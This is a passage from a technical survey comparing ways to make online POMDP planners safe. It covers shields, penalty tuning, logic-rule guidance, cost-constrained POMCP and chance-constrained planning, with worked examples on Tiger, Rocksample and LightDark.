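The calculation is optimistic because it assumes fresh, independent particles at every step, whereas POMCP reuses particles from its last search. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) points out that the number of these particles depends on how often the search visited the history that occurred, and that it can shrink over time. Suppose 30,000 of 40,000 simulations take the action the agent then executes, and the agent receives an observation with a probability of 1%. About 300 particles remain, so a state with probability 1 in 1,000 is missing about 74% of the time. The shield is therefore least reliable just after an unlikely observation.

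Sheng and colleagues rely on a large particle set in their work on moving pedestrians too, but they do not calculate how many particles are enough. The experiments on static maps can't settle the question either, because 300 shielded runs without a violation, counted across all methods and maps, are still compatible with an average failure rate of up to about 1% per run.

G-POMCP avoids the problem by using particles to estimate expected payoff but the exact belief support to check safety. It stores this support at each node of the tree and updates it from the model, not from the particles. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds however badly the particles approximate the belief. This requires a model that lists every possible transition, but computing a winning region requires one anyway.

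Updating a set of states at every step slows the planner's rollouts. On a rock-sampling problem with 10,207 states, G-POMCP took 184 seconds to prepare and then 0.8 seconds per decision. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also tracks the support separately, for agents that learn by trial and error. It divides the shield into connected parts to limit how many states a support can contain.

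## Guidance, cost limits and risk limits as alternatives to blocking

A shield makes an action unavailable however much it is worth. A designer can instead change what the planner optimises or where it searches, and leave every action on the table until the search has compared them. The literature on POMDP planning offers four main ways to do this:

| Method | What the designer specifies | What a perfect planner would guarantee |
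|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty | Points lost for each harmful event | The best return at that penalty, with no chosen limit on harm |
| Rule guidance | Features of the belief, and past runs to learn from | The best return, and nothing about harm |
| Limit on expected cost | A cost for each harmful event, and the average total allowed per run | An average within the limit |
| Limit on failure probability | Which events are failures, and how likely a failure may be in one run | A failure probability within the limit |

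Real planners only approximate the last column, because they estimate returns, costs and risks from a limited number of simulations.

### How much risk a penalty leaves

Suppose a risky action earns g points more than a safe one but causes harm with probability p, and each harmful event subtracts L points. A planner that maximises expected return takes the risky action whenever p < g/L.

The break-even risk for full speed on the longest stretch in speed control is 2.8% with the penalty of 100, as found earlier. A penalty of 1,000 lowers it to 0.28%, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero. The break-even risk also depends on the reward. On a stretch half as long, it is only 1.4% with a penalty of 100.

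If the planner is perfect, a large penalty limits the expected number of harmful events. Suppose some safe policy has an expected return of S, no policy can earn more than M before penalties, and each harmful event incurs a penalty of L. The best policy must do at least as well as the safe one, so its expected number of harmful events is at most (M − S)/L. On the 6 × 6 obstacle map of Sheng and colleagues, the robot needs at least five moves to reach the goal, so M is 995. Their best shielded planner averaged about 968 there, which can serve as S. With their collision penalty of 5, the bound is 5.4 collisions per run, which is too loose to be useful. With a penalty of 1,000, it is 0.027. But POMCP is not a perfect planner, and it needs many more simulations when the penalty is high.

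A designer who wants a particular failure rate has to find the right penalty by trial and error. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022) names this choice of weights as the approach's drawback. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) tried penalties from 10 to 1,000 on LightDark, a problem in which an agent on a line must stop within one unit of the origin. The agent's position sensor works well only near a light some distance away. With the same kind of neural network and search settings, an explicit limit on the failure probability gave a better combination of safety and return than the penalties did.

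### Rules that suggest actions

The shields of Mazzi and colleagues use rules to remove actions. In a later paper, *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (2023), Mazzi, Meli and others used rules only to steer the search. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) extended the method.

These rules need no expert template. The user supplies a vocabulary of features, such as the distance to a rock and the probability that it is valuable. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, then learns logical rules from examples. Each example pairs the features of one recorded belief with the action the planner took and the actions it did not take. ILASP looks for a short set of rules that explains as many examples as possible.

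For Rocksample, Meli and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks and kept the 492 with above-average returns. ILASP searched about 29,500 candidate rules in roughly six minutes. One of the rules it found suggests collecting a rock when the robot is standing on it and is at least 90% sure the rock is valuable.

The rules enter POMCP in two places:

- **In the search tree**, a suggested action starts with a value equal to the exploration constant c and a count of 10 visits, as if ten earlier simulations had gone very well.
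- **In the rollouts**, every action keeps some chance of selection, but a suggested action gets a weight equal to the share of examples its rule explains. Other actions get the lowest such share among all the rules. If these shares are 100% and 66%, a suggested action is about one and a half times as likely as any other.

The first change would help in the Tiger example with c = 40, where the agent had heard one roar and the search neglected "listen" because its only simulation had returned −96. If a rule suggests listening, "listen" starts with ten imaginary visits worth 40 each. After the same unlucky simulation, its average is (400 − 96)/11, or about 28. This is far above the −6.5 for opening the door, so the search keeps trying "listen" and soon finds its real value.

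A bad rule causes the opposite error. If it suggests opening the door after one roar, opening also starts with a value of 40. The true value of listening is about 6, and the average for opening falls below that only after 27 simulations. This would hardly affect a planner that runs thousands of simulations, but one that runs a few dozen might open the door. Meli and colleagues also tested rules learned from poor examples and report that the soft bias limits the damage, especially in POMCP.

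Guidance also handles simulated actions differently from a shield. Since a simulation has no belief of its own, Meli and colleagues use the root belief throughout and update only what the agent can observe, such as its position, so a simulated check of a rock never makes the robot more confident. A shield that used the root belief this way would wrongly block collecting the rock after a successful check, but with guidance the search can still try it.

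In Rocksample, guidance greatly reduced the number of simulations needed. With rules in both the tree and the rollouts, POMCP matched the return of the unguided planner using 2¹⁰ simulations instead of 2¹⁵, which cut the time per decision from about 1 second to 0.1. Rules in the tree alone helped much less, as in the Pac-Man experiments of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues. On a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks, much larger than the training map, these were the average returns:

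| Planner | Return | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| POMCP without rules | 9.83 ± 0.75 | not given |
| POMCP with learned rules | 13.99 ± 0.81 | 15.8 |
| POMCP with Silver and Veness's handwritten rules | 16.32 ± 0.71 | 34.3 |

In Pocman, a partially observable version of Pac-Man, neither the learned nor the handwritten rules made a significant difference. Meli and colleagues point out that Pocman has only four actions, so the search needs less guidance on which to try.

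These experiments measured return and time, but not how often unsafe events occurred. Because every action stays available, POMCP still converges to the best policy for its reward function as the number of simulations grows, but no rule can stop it from taking an action whose value it overestimates. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) also uses ILASP to learn from POMDP traces, but for actions that persist over several steps.

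### A limit on average cost

A constrained POMDP keeps harm out of the reward and counts it as a separate cost. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, extended POMCP to such problems. Their algorithm, CC-POMCP (Cost-Constrained POMCP), looks for a policy that will

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(bₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(bₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ,

where C is the expected cost of an action at a belief and ĉ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

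CC-POMCP stores an average return Q_R and an average cost Q_C for every action in the tree, and searches for the highest value of Q_R − λQ_C plus the usual exploration term. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of points that one unit of cost subtracts. It works like the penalty L, except that the algorithm sets it during the search. After each simulation, the update is

λ ← λ + α(Q_C(h₀, a) − ĉ),

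where h₀ is the current history, a is the action that looks best there and α is a step size that shrinks over time. If the expected cost is above the limit, λ rises and the search becomes more cautious. If it is below, λ falls. The algorithm also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

The Tiger problem shows where this process ends up. As before, there is no discounting. Each encounter with the tiger now has a cost of 1 instead of a reward penalty, and the average cost per run is limited to 0.01, or ten tigers per 1,000 runs. The treasure is still worth 10, and each listen still subtracts 1.

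| Policy | Tigers per 1,000 runs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of 2 | 30 | 7.01 |
| Open at a lead of 3 | 5.5 | 5.71 |
| Open at 2 in 18% of runs and at 3 in the rest | 10 | 5.95 |

When λ is below about 4, the best policy is to open after a single roar. Between about 4 and about 53, it is to open at a lead of 2. Both policies exceed the limit, so λ rises. Above 53, the best policy is to wait for a lead of at least 3, which leaves some of the allowance unused, so λ falls. At 53, leads of 2 and 3 are equally good, and the best policy chooses between them at random, in the proportion that uses up the allowance exactly. This is why CC-POMCP, by Lee and colleagues, randomises when several actions tie. With a shield that requires a lead of 3, the agent would meet 5.5 tigers per 1,000 runs, about half the limit of ten, and its expected return would be 0.24 lower.

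The limit applies to the average over runs, so single runs can exceed it. In this example, ten agents in every thousand still meet the tiger. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes such a threshold as the average cost allowed per episode. With an average limit of 1, nine runs in ten could have no cost and the tenth a cost of 10. If costs are never negative, a limit of ĉ guarantees only that a single run's total cost reaches x with probability at most ĉ/x.

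Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.95, a failure at step 50 counts as 0.077 of a failure, so a limit of 0.01 would allow up to 13% of runs to fail at that step.

Lee and colleagues varied the limit in the video game Pong, where the agent sees the full state and moving the paddle away from the centre has a cost:

| Cost limit | Average cost | Average score, agent to opponent |
|---|---|---|
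| 200 (no restriction) | 133.00 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.40 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.36 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

The agent's score fell only slightly until the limit dropped below 50, and then it fell sharply. At a limit of 20, the agent's cost also exceeded the limit. When the average cost is almost exactly at the limit, some runs must exceed it unless every run has the same cost.

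The theoretical guarantees are weaker than these averages might suggest. Lee and colleagues prove only that λ approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows, under an assumption about how quickly the search's errors shrink. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) still describes the guarantees for learning in constrained POMDPs as limited. Using a single λ for the whole tree can also lead the search to a poor plan, because a good plan may need to balance reward and cost differently at a later step. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) therefore gives each history its own λ.

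### A limit on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits how often runs fail, not how much they cost on average. In the form that Moss and colleagues use, the planner must

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(bₜ, aₜ)] subject to Pr(a failure at any step) ≤ Δ.

In the undiscounted Tiger example, this is the same as the cost limit because each run can fail only once and each failure has a cost of 1. The two differ when failures can repeat or vary in cost.

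A limit on the whole run is much stricter than the same limit on each action. The risk-aware rules for speed control were meant to keep the collision risk of each full-speed decision below 5%. If a robot took an independent 5% risk at each of the 35 decisions in a run, it would have an 83% chance of at least one collision. Keeping the risk for the whole run at 5% would limit each decision to a risk of about 0.15%.

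ConstrainedZero estimates the risk of the whole run with a neural network. Before deployment, it alternates between running the planner and training the network on the results. During the search it works as follows:

1. Each node of the tree holds a belief, not a single sampled state, so the planner can calculate the immediate failure probability p of an action.
2. At a new node, the network predicts the return and the probability p′ of a later failure. It also suggests promising actions.
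3. The planner combines the two risks as p + δ(1 − p)p′, where δ can reduce the weight of later failures. The average over simulations is the action's estimated risk, F(b, a).
4. The planner picks the most promising action among those whose estimated risk is within a threshold.
5. It then adjusts the threshold for that belief.

The fourth step blocks actions much as a shield does, but it relies on a learned estimate. The fifth adjusts the threshold for blocking. If the latest estimate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ. With a target Δ of 1%, one risky estimate raises the threshold as much as 99 safe ones lower it. The threshold in use never drops below the target but can rise above it, so the planner may execute an action whose estimated risk exceeds the target. The pedestrian shield of Sheng and colleagues uses the same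 statistical technique, but there a prediction error tends to make the shield stricter.

The adjustment ensures that some action is always available, and it mattered a great deal in the experiments. Each result below comes from 100 runs, and the returns include no penalty for failure:

| Problem and target | Adjusted threshold: failures / return | Fixed threshold: failures / return |
|---|---|---|
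| LightDark, 1% | 1% / 13.07 | 66% / 27.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 1% | 0% / −0.74 | 3% / −1.00 |
| Underground carbon storage, 5% | 5% / 2.62 | 69% / 6.18 |

Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit can be too conservative or too risky. A fixed limit may also work poorly because of the published selection formula, which multiplies an action's score by zero if the action fails the check. When every action fails, all the scores are zero and the choice no longer depends on risk.

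Adjusting the threshold made the LightDark agent safer but lowered its return. Stopping correctly earns 100 before discounting. With the fixed threshold, 34% of runs succeeded and the average return was 27.47, so a success was worth about 81. With the adjusted threshold, almost every run succeeded, but a success was worth only about 13, evidently because the agent spent much longer finding out where it was.

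One failure in 100 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, so the experiment does not establish that the planner meets its 1% target. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rate may differ from the target when the planner relies on approximations.

Another approach measures the severity of bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If a collision has a 3% probability and costs 100, the average cost is 3, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 60. The paper proves performance bounds under assumptions such as bounded costs. It measures risk one step at a time and lists the trade-off between this and the risk of a whole run as a limitation.

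### Comparisons with a shield

The closest thing to a shield in these experiments is the baseline that Lee and colleagues compared with CC-POMCP. It runs POMCP but blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, and it chooses at random if every action is blocked. On four Rocksample maps with a cost limit of 1, the baseline's average cost ranged from 12.7 to 16.3, while CC-POMCP's ranged from 0.09 to 0.79.

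The baseline failed because early simulations consist mostly of random actions, which incur high costs. The estimated cost of every action was therefore above the limit, so the planner blocked them all and acted at random, which kept the estimates high. A precomputed shield avoids this problem because whether it blocks an action does not depend on how well the search chooses later actions. The result shows the danger of blocking actions based on rough estimates when the fallback is poor, but it provides little evidence about the shields in earlier sections.

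Lee and colleagues and Moss and colleagues did not test their planners against a rule-based shield or a winning region. Mazzi and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues compared their shields with unshielded POMCP under one fixed penalty, mostly 100 in the first case and 5 for a collision in the second. They did not vary the penalty to find the best unshielded planner. The published numbers cannot be used to rank a shield against a cost limit or a chance constraint, because the problems, rewards and definitions of failure all differ.

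The methods differ in where they can be used. No policy in Tiger is certain to reach the treasure safely, so a reach-avoid shield cannot help there, but a limit of ten tiger encounters per 1,000 runs is workable. On the obstacle maps, a safe route exists, and a winning region can guarantee it if the model is complete and the belief support is exact. CC-POMCP needs only a simulator, but its guarantee holds only on average.

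*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) argues that constrained online planners struggle because they handle safety and performance in one tree search. Safety often requires frequent, rapid decisions, while performance benefits from looking far ahead in coarser steps. A precomputed shield separates part of the safety problem from the search, and a designer can still run a cost-limited planner behind it.
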